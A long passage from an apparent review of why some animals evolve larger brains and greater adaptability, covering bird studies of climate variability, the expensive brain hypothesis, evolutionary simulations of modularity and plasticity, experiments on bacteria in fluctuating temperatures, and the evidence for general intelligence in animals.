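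In the guppies, however, one region grew relatively independently of the rest of the brain. If natural selection often works this way, an animal can become better at a particular task without a noticeable change in total brain size. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (2024) makes the similar point that a specialised ability may need only a small network of neurons.

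Food-storing birds show that a harsh habitat can select for one skill without producing a larger brain or a more general intelligence. Clark's nutcrackers, which rely heavily on stored food, usually beat other members of the crow family in tests of spatial ability, while the highly social pinyon jays do better in tasks resembling social problems. Roth, LaDage and colleagues (2012) hand-raised black-capped chickadees from a harsh climate and a milder one in identical conditions. The birds from the harsh climate had better spatial memory and more neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, but their hippocampus was no larger.

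Brain size is an even poorer guide when the species are distantly related. *Bird brains* (2016) describes a study that found about twice as many neurons in the brains of songbirds and parrots as in primate brains of similar size. This may help explain why several kinds of bird perform about as well as great apes across a range of cognitive tasks (Güntürkün 2024, *Why birds are smart*). The problem seems less serious when birds are compared with other birds. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* (Fristoe and Botero 2019) cites evidence that birds with larger brains also have more neurons.

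Correcting for body size may be misleading. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) cites a comparison of mammals and birds in which absolute brain size predicted self-control, while relative brain size was only weakly linked to it. If the total number of neurons matters most, correcting for body size removes some of the information researchers want.

The measurements also contain errors. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, compared records for more than 1,000 bird species and found substantial differences between datasets in brain and body size. By the formula above, recording a 500-gram bird as 600 grams raises its expected brain mass by about 11%, so its calculated relative brain size is too low. Random errors usually hide real patterns more than they create false ones.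 But if datasets differ systematically, the choice of dataset could change a study's conclusion.

Relative brain size is therefore a rough measure of flexibility. It is useful for finding broad patterns across hundreds of related species, but not for ranking a few species by intelligence.

### Do large-brained animals survive better?

Birds that people release in a new region face conditions they did not evolve in. Daniel Sol, Richard Duncan and colleagues (2005), in *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments*, examined more than 600 such introductions. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish a population, apparently because they were more inclined to innovate. The birds' brains could not have evolved in response to their new homes, so this is good evidence that a large brain helps with novelty. It is less direct evidence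 about habitats that vary in familiar ways, such as those with cold winters.

The pattern extends beyond birds but has exceptions. *Smart Moves* (2011) found that introduced amphibians and reptiles with larger brains were more successful in six of seven regions of the world. In Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because food was too scarce to support a large brain. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* (2023) found no effect of relative brain size among parrots introduced to the United States, where only time since introduction mattered. Parrots as a group have very large brains, though, so differences among them may matter less than differences between parrots and other birds, such as pigeons.

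Sol, Székely and colleagues collected adult death rates for 303 wild populations of 224 bird species from polar, temperate and tropical regions. After they allowed for relatedness and differences between regions, species with larger brains relative to body size had lower death rates. Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007) illustrates the result with birds of similar weight. Cockatoos have brains three or four times as large as those of two kinds of grouse, the willow ptarmigan and the spruce grouse. The last column of the table assumes that the death rate stays the same each year.

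| Bird | Adults that die each year | Adults still alive after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cockatoos | 6–12% | 53–73% |
| Willow ptarmigan | About 35% | About 12% |
| Spruce grouse | 50% | About 3% |

Brain size can't account for all of this difference, because cockatoos and grouse also differ in climate, predators and diet. The link across all 224 species could partly arise because long lives favour larger brains, since learning can be more useful over a longer life. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (2017) found a similar link across 384 species, but that correlation doesn't show which trait caused the other either.

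The cognitive buffer hypothesis more specifically predicts that a large brain should help most where conditions vary most. Fristoe and colleagues tested this with the North American Breeding Bird Survey, in which volunteers travel fixed routes every year, stop every half mile, and count all the birds they see or hear in three minutes. They used counts from 1985 to 2014 for 126 species of land bird. For each species, they separated yearly fluctuations from the long-term trend and allowed for differences between routes and observers. They then compared the size of those fluctuations with the climate where the species lived.

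Large-brained species had fairly steady populations in both stable and variable climates, while small-brained species had less steady populations where the climate was more variable. The hypothesis predicts this pattern. A general link between large brains and long lives is a harder way to explain it, because long-lived species had steadier populations than short-lived ones only in mild, predictable climates. Fristoe and colleagues also considered body size, the number of young and the range of habitats each species used, but the final model included none of these.

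That model explained only 22% of the differences in stability, so many other things affect bird numbers too. Crowding may be one of them, since a population may fall after a good year because there are too many birds for the available food. Fristoe and colleagues could check this only in the 27 species whose numbers showed no long-term trend. Biologists are unsure how these species are related, so the researchers repeated the analysis with 1,000 possible family trees. The effect of brain size was in the same direction, but it was statistically significant with only 41% of the trees.

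### Larger brains in changeable climates

Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, looked for larger brains in birds from more variable habitats, the pattern that the cognitive buffer hypothesis is meant to explain. They estimated the brain volume of 4,744 museum specimens from 1,217 species by filling each skull with lead shot and measuring how much it held. They estimated how much food varied between seasons and between years from 15 years of satellite images showing how green the land was within each species' range. For birds that stay in one place all year, they also measured how long snow covered the ground.

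These resident species had larger relative brain sizes where greenness varied more between seasons or between years, and where snow lasted longer. All three usually increase towards the poles, so the researchers used a statistical method to separate this overall pattern from variation between years at lower latitudes, such as occasional droughts. Both the overall pattern and the lower-latitude variation were linked to larger brains, even after the researchers controlled for diet, habitat, social behaviour and the time young birds take to develop.

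The effect was small, however. Body size, environmental variation and relatedness together accounted for more than 87% of the differences in absolute brain size, with environmental variation accounting for 4%. But environmental variation explained 19% of the differences among woodpeckers and their relatives, and 44% among owls. Among Galliformes, the group that includes grouse, pheasants and chickens, the link disappeared or reversed.

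Migratory birds are a useful comparison because they avoid much of the variation by leaving for the winter. Sayol and colleagues found no link between migrants' brain size and the variability of the places where they breed. Migrants also had smaller relative brain sizes than residents, and the species that flew furthest had the smallest. This fits the cognitive buffer hypothesis, but it would also make sense if long flights left less energy for the brain.

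Other parts of an animal's way of life seem to matter too. Hardie and Cooney (2022) compared 1,886 bird species in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain* and found that brain size strongly depended on how and where a species finds food and how developed its chicks are when they hatch. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish may also owe their large brains to the challenges of their surroundings instead of social life, according to LSE's *New research finds ecological factors, not social behaviour, explain brain size* (2026). But a way of life can be demanding without being variable. For example, getting grubs out of wood is hard even if the wood and the grubs are the same all year.

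### Which came first?

Large brains and changeable climates could be linked because lineages evolve larger brains after entering such climates, or because lineages that already have large brains are better at settling there. Fristoe and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by reconstructing the history of 1,288 non-migratory species.

Comparing related living species can show whether large brains evolved before or after a move to a changeable climate. If ten related species all have large brains but only one lives in a changeable climate, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had a large brain and one lineage later moved. If all ten live in changeable climates but only one has a large brain, the lineage was probably already living in a changeable climate when its brain grew. If all ten have both, we can't tell from the comparison which came first.

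Fristoe and colleagues applied this reasoning to the whole family tree. They classed each species' brain as large or small and its climate as variable or stable, which gives four combinations. They then estimated how often lineages switched between these combinations to produce the species alive today. Any cut-off between "large" and "small" is arbitrary, so they tried several. When they divided the species at the median, their reconstructions averaged 102 changes from small to large brains and 253 moves from stable to variable climates, which gave them many events to compare.

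If variable climates cause larger brains to evolve, lineages in those climates should change from small to large brains more often. The researchers found no support for this with any combination of cut-offs. When they split both brain size and climate at the median, they found weak evidence that large brains were slightly more likely to evolve in stable climates. But they found strong evidence that large-brained lineages moved from stable to variable climates more often than small-brained ones. Large-brained lineages did not move in the other direction more often, so these birds were not simply more likely to move between climates.

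Parrots, hornbills and bowerbirds have some of the largest brains for their body size among birds, yet they seem to have evolved them without living in especially harsh or variable climates. Crows and woodpeckers live in variable climates today, but it is unclear whether their ancestors did before they evolved larger brains. Fristoe and colleagues conclude that variable climates can select for larger brains but probably did not cause many of the main increases in brain size among birds.

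The method has several weaknesses. The climate data come from 1900 to 2005, while many of the changes probably happened millions of years ago, when climates were different. A lineage might have stayed in one place while the climate around it became more variable, and Fristoe and colleagues acknowledge that large-brained birds may have survived such changes rather than moving in from elsewhere. Dividing brains into two classes also hides some growth. If a lineage entered a variable climate with a brain just above the median and its brain then doubled in size, the analysis would show no change.

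The method also assumes that brain size and climate don't affect how often lineages split or die out. Small-brained birds may have moved into variable climates as often as large-brained birds did, but died out and left no living descendants to count. In that case, large brains would have helped birds survive in these places rather than reach them.

Climate variability may also be the wrong kind to measure. Parrots and hornbills often live where the weather is steady, but they have to find trees whose fruit ripens at different times and in different places. Fristoe and colleagues mention this possibility but warn against counting every challenge as variability. Remembering where trees are and inventing a new way to feed are different abilities, and a hypothesis that covered both would be hard to disprove.

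Sayol and colleagues instead modelled brain size as moving over many generations towards an optimum that depends on where a lineage lives. In the model that best fitted the data, the optimum was larger for residents of temperate regions than for residents of the tropics, which is consistent with brains having grown after lineages left the tropics. They could not rule out that the ancestors already had large brains. But they argue that large brains use so much energy that they would be unlikely to persist in variable climates unless they were useful there.

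The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Fristoe and colleagues counted switches between two classes, while Sayol and colleagues estimated a gradual pull within each region. Large-brained birds could have settled more successfully in variable climates and then evolved somewhat larger brains there. But if a large brain usually came first, its use in a variable climate can explain only why the lineage kept it or enlarged it further, and something else must explain its origin.

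Birds seem to have evolved larger brains after colonising remote islands. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* (2018) found that island birds have larger relative brain sizes than their closest mainland relatives. However, the ancestors of birds that colonised islands did not have larger brains than the ancestors of birds that stayed on the mainland. Successful colonists include small-brained pigeons and rails as well as large-brained crows and parrots. Island birds may have evolved larger brains because they can't easily leave when food runs short and have to cope where they are.

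### Small brains in hard winters

Grouse survive northern winters with some of the smallest brains, relative to body size, of any birds. Fristoe and Botero asked whether grouse are a rare exception or an example of another way to survive. They divided 1,280 non-migratory species among six climate zones and compared the relative brain sizes in each zone with 10,000 random samples from the worldwide list. In most of the world, intermediate brain sizes were the most common. In the coldest and least predictable zone, both large and small brains were unusually common, and intermediate ones were almost absent.

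Nearly all the small-brained birds in this zone can live on buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are available all winter but require a large gut to digest. Their large bodies store more fat and lose heat more slowly, and they produce many young to replace those that die. Small-brained birds in the tropics have more varied diets, and some breed slowly. The large-brained birds of the north eat richer food and raise fewer young. Some store food, forage in groups or switch between ways of feeding. WashU's *Big brains or big guts* names ravens and Canada jays as examples.

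Fristoe and Botero suggest that a medium-sized brain is too small to solve the problems of winter but uses energy needed for a large gut or many young. This resembles Levins's concave fitness set, in which a compromise does worse than either extreme. The small-brained group could, however, reflect the success of only a few ancestors. The random samples treated species as independent, but grouse all descend from one ancestor, so ten grouse species are not ten independent cases of the same adaptation. Migratory birds that breed in the same zone had the usual spread of brain sizes, so winter is the likely cause of the gap between small and large brains.

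The expensive brain hypothesis, which Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik set out in 2009, holds that a larger brain can evolve only if an animal takes in more energy or spends less on something else. Seasonal scarcity should therefore limit brain size, because the brain needs energy even when there is little food. The cognitive buffer hypothesis instead predicts that scarcity favours larger brains, because food becomes harder to find.

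Breeding experiments give mixed evidence that larger brains require such trade-offs. Guppies that Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred for larger brains had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Researchers have reported neither effect in the guppies bred for a larger telencephalon, but plentiful food may have hidden a disadvantage, as it may in other laboratory experiments.

Studies of wild primates suggest that both hypotheses are partly right. Janneke van Woerden and colleagues (2010) found that lemurs and lorises that experienced greater seasonal changes had smaller brains for their body size. In a 2012 study of African and Asian monkeys and apes, they compared how much each habitat varied by season with how much the animals' energy intake varied. Species whose intake varied more had smaller brains. But species with larger brains kept their intake steadier relative to the seasonality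 of their habitats, presumably by finding other food when their usual food was scarce. These two effects can cancel out, which may be why studies that compare brain size only with habitat often find no clear link in primates.

Frogs fit the expensive brain hypothesis better. *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs* (2017) found smaller brains in species from more seasonal places. A frog that spends the winter inactive can't use its brain to find food but still has to supply it with energy, whereas a jay can use its brain all winter to find the thousands of seeds it has stored. So the effect of seasonality may depend on whether the animal can use its brain to get food during the shortage.

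Energy also seems to affect how brain size differs between classes of vertebrates. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, point out that larger brains generally improve an animal's abilities, so usefulness alone can't explain why these differences are so large. They find that parental investment and body temperature help to explain them. A mother that puts more energy into each egg or baby, for example, can give it a larger brain before it has to feed itself.

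### Evolving brain size in a simulation

Simulations can rerun evolution, which comparisons between living species can't do. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025) evolved artificial neural networks that controlled simulated animals searching a grid for food. Colours marked each item as edible or poisonous, and the colours changed with the seasons. The networks' size evolved over 400 generations, and each animal also learned during its life.

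In one version, an animal's energy use was proportional to the size of its network. At the starting size, it used the energy of one food item every 100 steps. Networks evolved to be smaller when there were more seasons (rank correlation −0.43). Animals also found less food when there were more seasons, so they had less energy to support a large network. In the other version, network size did not affect energy use, and the number of seasons made no difference to the size that evolved.

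In a second simulation, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026, *Big Brains and Changing Environments*) tested whether populations evolve differently if they live in a constant world before a seasonal one. They kept some populations in a world with four seasons for all 1,100 generations and moved others there from a constant world, either suddenly or in stages. Larger networks again used more energy. When each change of season brought new, unpredictable colours, the populations that started in the constant world ended with larger networks and gathered more food than those that had always had seasons. When the same colours returned each season, only the populations that moved suddenly ended with larger networks, and neither they nor those that moved in stages gathered more food than the populations that had always had seasons.

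This matches the order that Fristoe and colleagues inferred for birds, in which larger brains came before variable conditions. But the networks hardly grew in the constant world, where the correlation between size and generation was only 0.04. The difference in size arose mainly because networks shrank in the seasonal world, and those that moved there later also began to shrink. Their larger size at the end may therefore have been left over from the constant world rather than maintained by selection. The networks may also have had time in the constant world to evolve a good way of learning before the colours began to change. If so, how they learned, rather than their size, could explain why they gathered more food.

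## Does adapting to varied conditions prepare a lineage for new ones?

Adapting to varied conditions can prepare a lineage for new ones if the new conditions have something in common with the old. In computer simulations, populations that evolved under changing demands adapted faster to new combinations of those demands, but no faster to unrelated demands. Experiments with bacteria have given mixed results.

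### A by-product of past selection

Selection can favour a trait only for its effects in conditions that a population has already met, not for its future usefulness. Any readiness for new conditions, such as large-brained birds show when released in new regions, must be a by-product of adapting to old ones.

Suppose a mammal species has lived through cold, wet periods and warm, dry ones. It needs thick fur in the cold and a waterproof coat in the wet. In one lineage, a single gene turns on both traits, while in another, each trait has its own gene. Past selection would, if anything, favour the single gene, because one mutation is enough to adapt whenever the climate changes. But when a cold, dry period arrives, only the lineage with separate genes can quickly evolve thick fur without waterproofing.

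Biologists call a lineage's ability to evolve useful new traits "evolvability". Even a lineage of bacteria that never learn anything can have it.

### Past environments as training examples

Richard Watson, Kostas Kouvaris and colleagues compare this problem with overfitting in machine learning. A network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples instead of the general pattern, so it does well on those examples and badly on new ones. Past environments correspond to the training examples, and future environments to the new ones. The mammals with a single gene for fur and waterproofing have overfitted, because cold and wet just happened to occur together. *Evolutionary Connectionism* argues that this is "much more than a superficial analogy", because the same simple principles govern how both kinds of system change the connections between their parts.

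Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues tested the comparison in *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017) by simulating insect-like creatures. Each creature has four body parts, such as wings or antennae, and four genes control each part. Every part has two useful forms, which makes 16 useful creatures. These form eight pairs of exact opposites, and the researchers counted only one creature from each pair. They let a population evolve in environments that favoured three of those eight, and kept the other five to test how well it generalised.

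A creature develops from an initial pattern of gene activity. Its genes then strengthen or weaken each other's activity until an adult form emerges. Both the initial pattern and the links between genes can mutate, but the links change much more slowly. The fitness of an adult is

½(1 + m) − λc,

where m is its match to the favoured form, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match, c is the cost of the links, and λ sets how much that cost matters. In the first simulations, λ was zero.

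After the population evolved, the researchers kept its gene links, gave it thousands of random initial patterns, and recorded which adult forms developed. This showed which forms new mutations would tend to produce.

| Generations between changes of environment | Forms that development mostly produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise that no environment had favoured |
| 40,000 | All three past forms, and three new ones less often |
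| 2 million | The first two past forms |
| 4 million | The first past form only |

No rate of change led to a population that could produce all eight forms. At moderate rates, the population at first became better adapted to both past and unseen environments. Later, it kept improving in past environments but got worse in unseen ones, as happens when a neural network overfits.

Three examples are too few to avoid coincidences. For any two body parts, a creature scores 1 if both are present or both are absent, and −1 if only one is present. Across all eight creatures the average score is zero, because the parts vary independently. Across three creatures the total must be odd, so the average is at least a third above or below zero. A population that matches its past perfectly will therefore have links between unrelated parts.

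### How costs and noise can help

Engineers often reduce overfitting by penalising complicated networks or adding random noise to the training examples. Kouvaris and colleagues tried the biological equivalents, a penalty on links between genes and random noise in the environment. The penalty is plausible in nature because a cell uses energy to make the proteins that regulate its genes, and natural environments are rarely exactly the same twice.

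Noise made the population produce the new forms slightly more often, but it only delayed overfitting. A penalty based on the square of each link's strength gave a similar improvement and stopped the later decline. A penalty based on the strength itself worked much better, and the population came to produce all eight forms, including one it could not produce under any other condition.

The two penalties differ in how they affect weak links. Suppose one link has a strength of 1 and another 0.1. If mutations weaken each by 0.01, the first penalty falls by 0.0199 for the strong link but only 0.0019 for the weak one, while the second penalty falls by 0.01 for both. Coincidences between body parts tend to produce weak links because they don't hold in every environment. The second penalty removes these links and leaves the strong ones within each part, which are useful in every environment.

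The populations that had evolved with noise or penalties also adapted faster when the researchers held their gene links fixed and selected for each of the eight forms in turn. Selection had rewarded creatures for matching the current environment with a low penalty, never for adapting quickly. The way to match a series of environments with the lowest penalty was to represent only what they had in common.

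This worked because the researchers had built the environments from independent parts, so a penalty that removed weak links suited them. The size of the penalty also mattered. The population generalised perfectly when λ was 0.22, but when λ was 0.4, the penalty outweighed the benefit of having links and the population retained nothing about its past. If real environments contained many weak but genuine connections, a penalty on links could remove useful information.

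### Goals that share parts

Earlier simulations had found that changing environments could themselves separate a network into parts. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved networks towards goals that changed over time but always combined the same subgoals, which they called modularly varying goals. The networks became modular, with a fairly separate part for each subgoal. Networks that evolved towards a constant goal usually did not, even though that goal could also be divided into subgoals.

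Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested whether such populations were also ready for goals they had never met. They evolved logic circuits with four inputs, each either true or false. One goal was

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z),

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Every 20 generations, the goal could change by swapping one XOR for EQ, which is true if the two inputs are the same. A single swap changes the correct output for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that was perfect before the swap is suddenly wrong half the time.

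Within a few thousand generations, the circuits could usually adapt to each swap with one or two mutations. Circuits that had evolved under a constant goal needed about five times as many mutations and a dozen times as many generations. But by then the first group's ancestors had already been through the same swaps, so this result shows only that the genomes had stored information about past goals.

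Parter and colleagues made circuits that had evolved under varying conditions compete on new goals against an equal number that had evolved under constant conditions. Descendants of the circuits from varying conditions took over in about 75% of runs when the new goal combined familiar subgoals in a new way, and in about 70% when one subgoal was itself new. When the goal was a random function, each side won about half the time. Varied experience therefore helped only when the new goal had the same overall structure as the old ones.

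The advantage came from how mutations affected the circuits. In circuits that evolved under varying conditions, a typical mutation in one module changed the others only about a quarter as much as in circuits from constant conditions, so evolution could alter one module without damaging the rest. Each individual's genome was a few mutations away from many useful alternatives. The populations from varying conditions also had less genetic variety, so their fast adaptation did not come from keeping a mixture of specialists.

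Parter and colleagues found weaker effects when they evolved RNA molecules to fold into particular shapes. Molecules evolved under varying goals won about 68% of contests over new combinations of familiar shapes, but had no significant advantage when part of the shape was new. Any molecule that folds into a shape made of separate loops is modular by definition, whereas a circuit can compute a modular function without being modular itself. Varying the goals could therefore do less to make the molecules modular.

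The adaptable circuits usually contained more logic gates than the best circuits for a single goal. When Parter and colleagues held the goal constant and slightly penalised circuits with more than ten gates, their adaptability declined rapidly, within a few tens of generations.

A penalty on complexity destroyed readiness here but created it in Kouvaris and colleagues' simulations. One difference is that the goal here had stopped changing, so a tangled circuit that solved only the current goal was good enough. The penalty also applied to gates here and to links in their simulations. A circuit can save gates by using the same gate for two subgoals, which ties them together, whereas a creature saves links by keeping unrelated parts separate. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that selecting for good performance and low connection costs produced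 networks that were more modular and more evolvable than selecting for performance alone. They propose connection costs as a direct cause of modularity, so a modular network in nature is not good evidence that its ancestors faced varying goals.

Modularity can also evolve without any change in goals over time. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes how this can happen when a single genotype has to produce different patterns of gene activity in different parts of the body. Alternating goals do not always produce modules. In the simulations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the favoured pattern alternated as hosts and parasites evolved against each other. The networks became highly sensitive to mutation, which let them change quickly, but they did not become more modular.

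### Plasticity that selection opposes

Lineages in these simulations still need new mutations to adapt to a change. A plastic animal could respond at once, but if each individual meets only one environment and plasticity uses extra energy, selection in that environment favours a fixed trait. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) showed in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* that plasticity can evolve anyway.

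In their model, an individual's trait is

P = a + bC,

where C is a cue from the environment, a is the value of the trait when the cue is zero, and b is how strongly the trait responds to the cue. There are ten environments, and the best trait value changes in a straight line with the cue. One combination of a and b therefore suits all ten, but any response to the cue reduces fitness.

When the environment changed every 4,000 generations on average, the population evolved a new fixed trait after each change. When the environment changed every generation, the population evolved the ideal plastic response, even though each individual experienced only one environment.

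To see why, suppose the best trait value always equals the cue, and both a and b start at zero. If the cue is 2, the trait must rise, so mutations that increase either a or b are useful. If the cue then becomes −2, the trait must fall. Mutations that reduce a are now useful, and they undo the earlier increase. But mutations that increase b are still useful, because multiplying a larger b by a negative cue lowers the trait. Over many changes in the cue, a moves back and forth while b keeps growing.

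If the cue instead stays at 2 for thousands of generations, the population has time to reach the right trait value, perhaps with a at 0.4 and b at 0.8. Selection then moves a towards 2 and b towards zero, because this produces the same trait with less of the fitness loss that plasticity causes. When the cue changes, the population has no plastic response left.

Biologists had explained such plasticity by the higher long-run growth of plastic lineages, but this advantage matters only if they coexist with non-plastic lineages through many changes of environment. Rago and colleagues ruled this out in their model by keeping only one lineage at a time, so that each new mutant either replaced it at once or disappeared. Plasticity still evolved under rapid change. It also evolved when the environment changed every 4,000 generations, if mutations were a hundred times smaller than before. The outcome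 depended on how far the population could adapt to one environment before the next arrived. Rago and colleagues compare this to the learning rate, or step size, in machine learning.

This seems to conflict with Kouvaris and colleagues' finding that very rapid change produced a single compromise form. The results probably differ because the individuals in Rago and colleagues' study receive a cue, which lets one genotype produce a different trait in each environment. Without a cue, a genotype that faces a different environment every two generations can at best produce one form that is tolerable in all of them.

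The model also makes the general rule easy to find. It represents responses as a straight line, which has only two adjustable numbers and so can't store ten unrelated responses, and the rule linking the ten environments was also a straight line. An eleventh environment would presumably cause difficulty only if it fell off that line. Plasticity may also be less of a burden in nature than in the model, because researchers have found no cost of plasticity for the vast majority of traits they have examined. But Rago and colleagues argue that unreliable cues would select against plasticity much as a direct cost would.

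### Bacteria from fluctuating temperatures

The best-known laboratory evidence for readiness for new conditions comes from the bacterium *Serratia marcescens*. In *Fluctuating temperature leads to evolution of thermal generalism*, Ketola, Mikonranta and colleagues (2013) let some populations evolve at a constant 31°C and others at temperatures that varied daily between 24°C and 38°C, with the same mean. The populations from fluctuating temperatures grew better than those kept at 31°C, both across a range of temperatures and in new environments, including ones that contained parasitic viruses.

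Viruses and temperature changes have no obvious connection, but both may damage cells in ways that the same protective mechanisms can limit. Alternatively, the bacteria may have become better at growing in general, in which case their success with viruses would not be a specific readiness for new conditions. Saarinen's (2016) doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Temperature Tolerance and Invasiveness in a Fluctuating Thermal Environment*, found that bacteria that had adapted to fluctuating temperatures were also more successful at invading communities of other bacteria.

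A larger experiment found much narrower benefits. Saarinen, Laakso and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptation to fluctuations in temperature by nine species of bacteria*, kept ten populations of each species at a constant 30°C, and ten more at temperatures that moved between 20°C, 30°C and 40°C every two hours. After 79 days, the bacteria from fluctuating temperatures produced more biomass than those from constant temperatures when tested in fluctuating temperatures, but they had no advantage at a constant 20°C, 30°C or 40°C. At 30°C, eight of the nine species grew more slowly if they came from fluctuating temperatures, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them.

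None of these temperatures was new to the bacteria from fluctuating conditions. They seem to have adapted to the changes themselves, perhaps by adjusting quickly after each one, which wouldn't help at a constant temperature. If adaptation to fluctuations doesn't carry over even to familiar temperatures held constant, researchers can't assume that it carries over to unfamiliar stresses.

Fluctuations can also make further evolution harder. Ketola and Kronholm (2023), in *Experimental evolution of evolutionary potential in fluctuating environments*, studied populations of *Serratia marcescens* that had evolved for about 140 generations at either a constant 31°C or rapidly changing temperatures. They measured 12 clones from each population four times under identical conditions to separate genetic differences between clones from non-genetic variation between measurements of the same clone.

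Genetic variation in biomass was similar in all treatments, but non-genetic variation was 1.9 times as high in populations from smooth fluctuations as in those from constant conditions, and 2.2 times as high in those from abrupt fluctuations. When more of the variation is non-genetic, the bacteria that do best are less likely to be the ones with the best genes, so selection works more slowly. Ketola and Kronholm suggest that the extra variation could be a form of bet-hedging or a side effect of plasticity. They did not test whether the populations adapted more slowly to new conditions. The ancestor had even more non-genetic variation than its descendants, so fluctuations may have preserved some of the original variation instead of creating more.

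For an extreme condition, direct exposure may be the best preparation. In a 133-day experiment, *Rapid evolutionary adaptation to elevated salt concentrations in pathogenic freshwater bacteria* found that *Serratia marcescens* became clearly more tolerant of salt when it evolved under constantly high concentrations than under fluctuating ones. But such specialised adaptation often reduces fitness in other conditions. Malusare, Zilio and Fronhofer (2022), in *Evolution of thermal performance curves*, combined 47 selection experiments on temperature and found that organisms that adapted to higher temperatures became less fit at lower ones, so their range of tolerance shifted rather than widened. The statistical analysis excluded fluctuating temperatures, so it can't show whether fluctuations would have widened the range.

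### More variation or shared structure?

In the simulations, varying the goals was not enough to prepare populations for new ones. When Parter and colleagues alternated between two randomly chosen goals, populations usually found no good solution that could adapt quickly to both. Some pairs of unrelated goals happened to have solutions only a few mutations apart, so populations could switch between them quickly. But these populations generally adapted very poorly to any third goal.

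A new environment can help a lineage generalise if it separates conditions that had always occurred together. For mammals that had experienced only cold, wet periods and warm, dry ones, a single cold, dry period would favour separate control of fur and waterproofing, while a hundred more cold, wet periods would not. The number of environments therefore matters less than whether conditions vary independently across them. AI researchers can measure how many training tasks a network needs before it stops relying on stored answers, but biologists have no comparable figure for a living population.

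It is also uncertain how often nature provides the right kind of variation. Parter and colleagues argue that such variation is common, because every environment requires organisms to find food, avoid predators and reproduce, though in different ways. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* expresses more doubt, because modularly varying goals produce modularity only at certain rates of change and not in every type of network, and nobody knows how many natural environments change this way.

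*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* found that bacteria from changing habitats tend to have more modular networks of chemical reactions for processing food than bacteria from stable habitats. This fits the simulations, but changing habitats may also differ in the kinds of food they contain. Also, a measure of how much a habitat varies doesn't show whether its demands recur in new combinations.

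An experiment could test this directly by varying two conditions, such as temperature and salt. Researchers would expose one set of populations to hot salty, hot fresh, and cold fresh water, then test them in cold salty water. Another set would go through as many changes between unrelated stresses before the same test. The temperature experiments on bacteria varied only one condition, so they can't separate the effect of shared structure from the effect of change itself.

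## Is variability enough to explain general intelligence?

Variability alone can't explain human-level general intelligence, because antelopes, pigs, baboons, *Paranthropus* and many other lineages lived through the same climate swings as *Homo* without evolving it. Something else about our ancestors must have mattered, such as how they got their food, how they dealt with rivals and partners, or how much they learned from each other. Choosing between these explanations is hard because human brain expansion was a unique event and experiments on it are impossible, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*

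### Do an animal's abilities go together?

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, take general intelligence in animals to mean reasoning and flexible behaviour that work across different kinds of problem. Researchers usually look for it by giving many individuals several different tests. If individuals that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single factor, called g, can summarise what the scores have in common. Burkart and colleagues use g for differences within a species and a capital G for differences between species.

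In people, g typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in test scores. Most studies of mice find between 30% and 40%. Mice with higher g also did better at two reasoning tasks, one of which required them to work out by elimination what an unfamiliar item meant.

These percentages sound more impressive than they are. If k tests all correlate with each other equally, with a correlation of r, the main factor accounts for

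(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variation. With five completely unrelated tests, r is zero and the factor still accounts for 20%. The 38% from five tasks in the mouse study that Cross and colleagues cite needs an average correlation of only a little over 0.2. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of abilities and found an average of 0.185, which they consider relatively weak support for general intelligence. At that level, an animal's score on one test accounts for about 3% of the variation in its score on another.

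The real correlation between abilities may be stronger than the measured one, because a distracted or frightened animal can do badly on a test it could have passed. If animals' scores on each test correlate at only 0.5 from one day to the next, this random error makes the measured correlation half the real one.

The evidence on differences between species looks stronger. Burkart and colleagues describe a study of 62 primate species in which one factor accounted for 65% of the variation in innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food. Species that scored high on this factor tended to have larger brains. But Shuker, Barrett and colleagues object in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (2017) that people who watch a large group see more of every kind of behaviour, so counts of these behaviours could rise together for reasons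 unrelated to intelligence.

Laboratory tests avoid that bias. Burkart and colleagues compared a general score from one set of primate experiments with self-control scores from another, and the general score accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in self-control. But the tests may suit some species better than others. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, argue that nonhuman vertebrates appear to differ in kind because researchers fail to allow for such influences on test results.

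### One ability or many?

Abilities can correlate even if the brain has a separate mechanism for each. In a commentary published with Burkart and colleagues' article, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch explain that a harmful mutation often affects several abilities at once. A mutation that slows all nerve cells, for instance, would make a mouse worse at finding its way, recognising smells and remembering danger. Individuals with fewer such mutations would do better at all these tasks without a general problem-solving ability. Franck Ramus concludes in another commentary that g needs no evolutionary explanation of its own, because separate mechanisms share genes and brain tissue.

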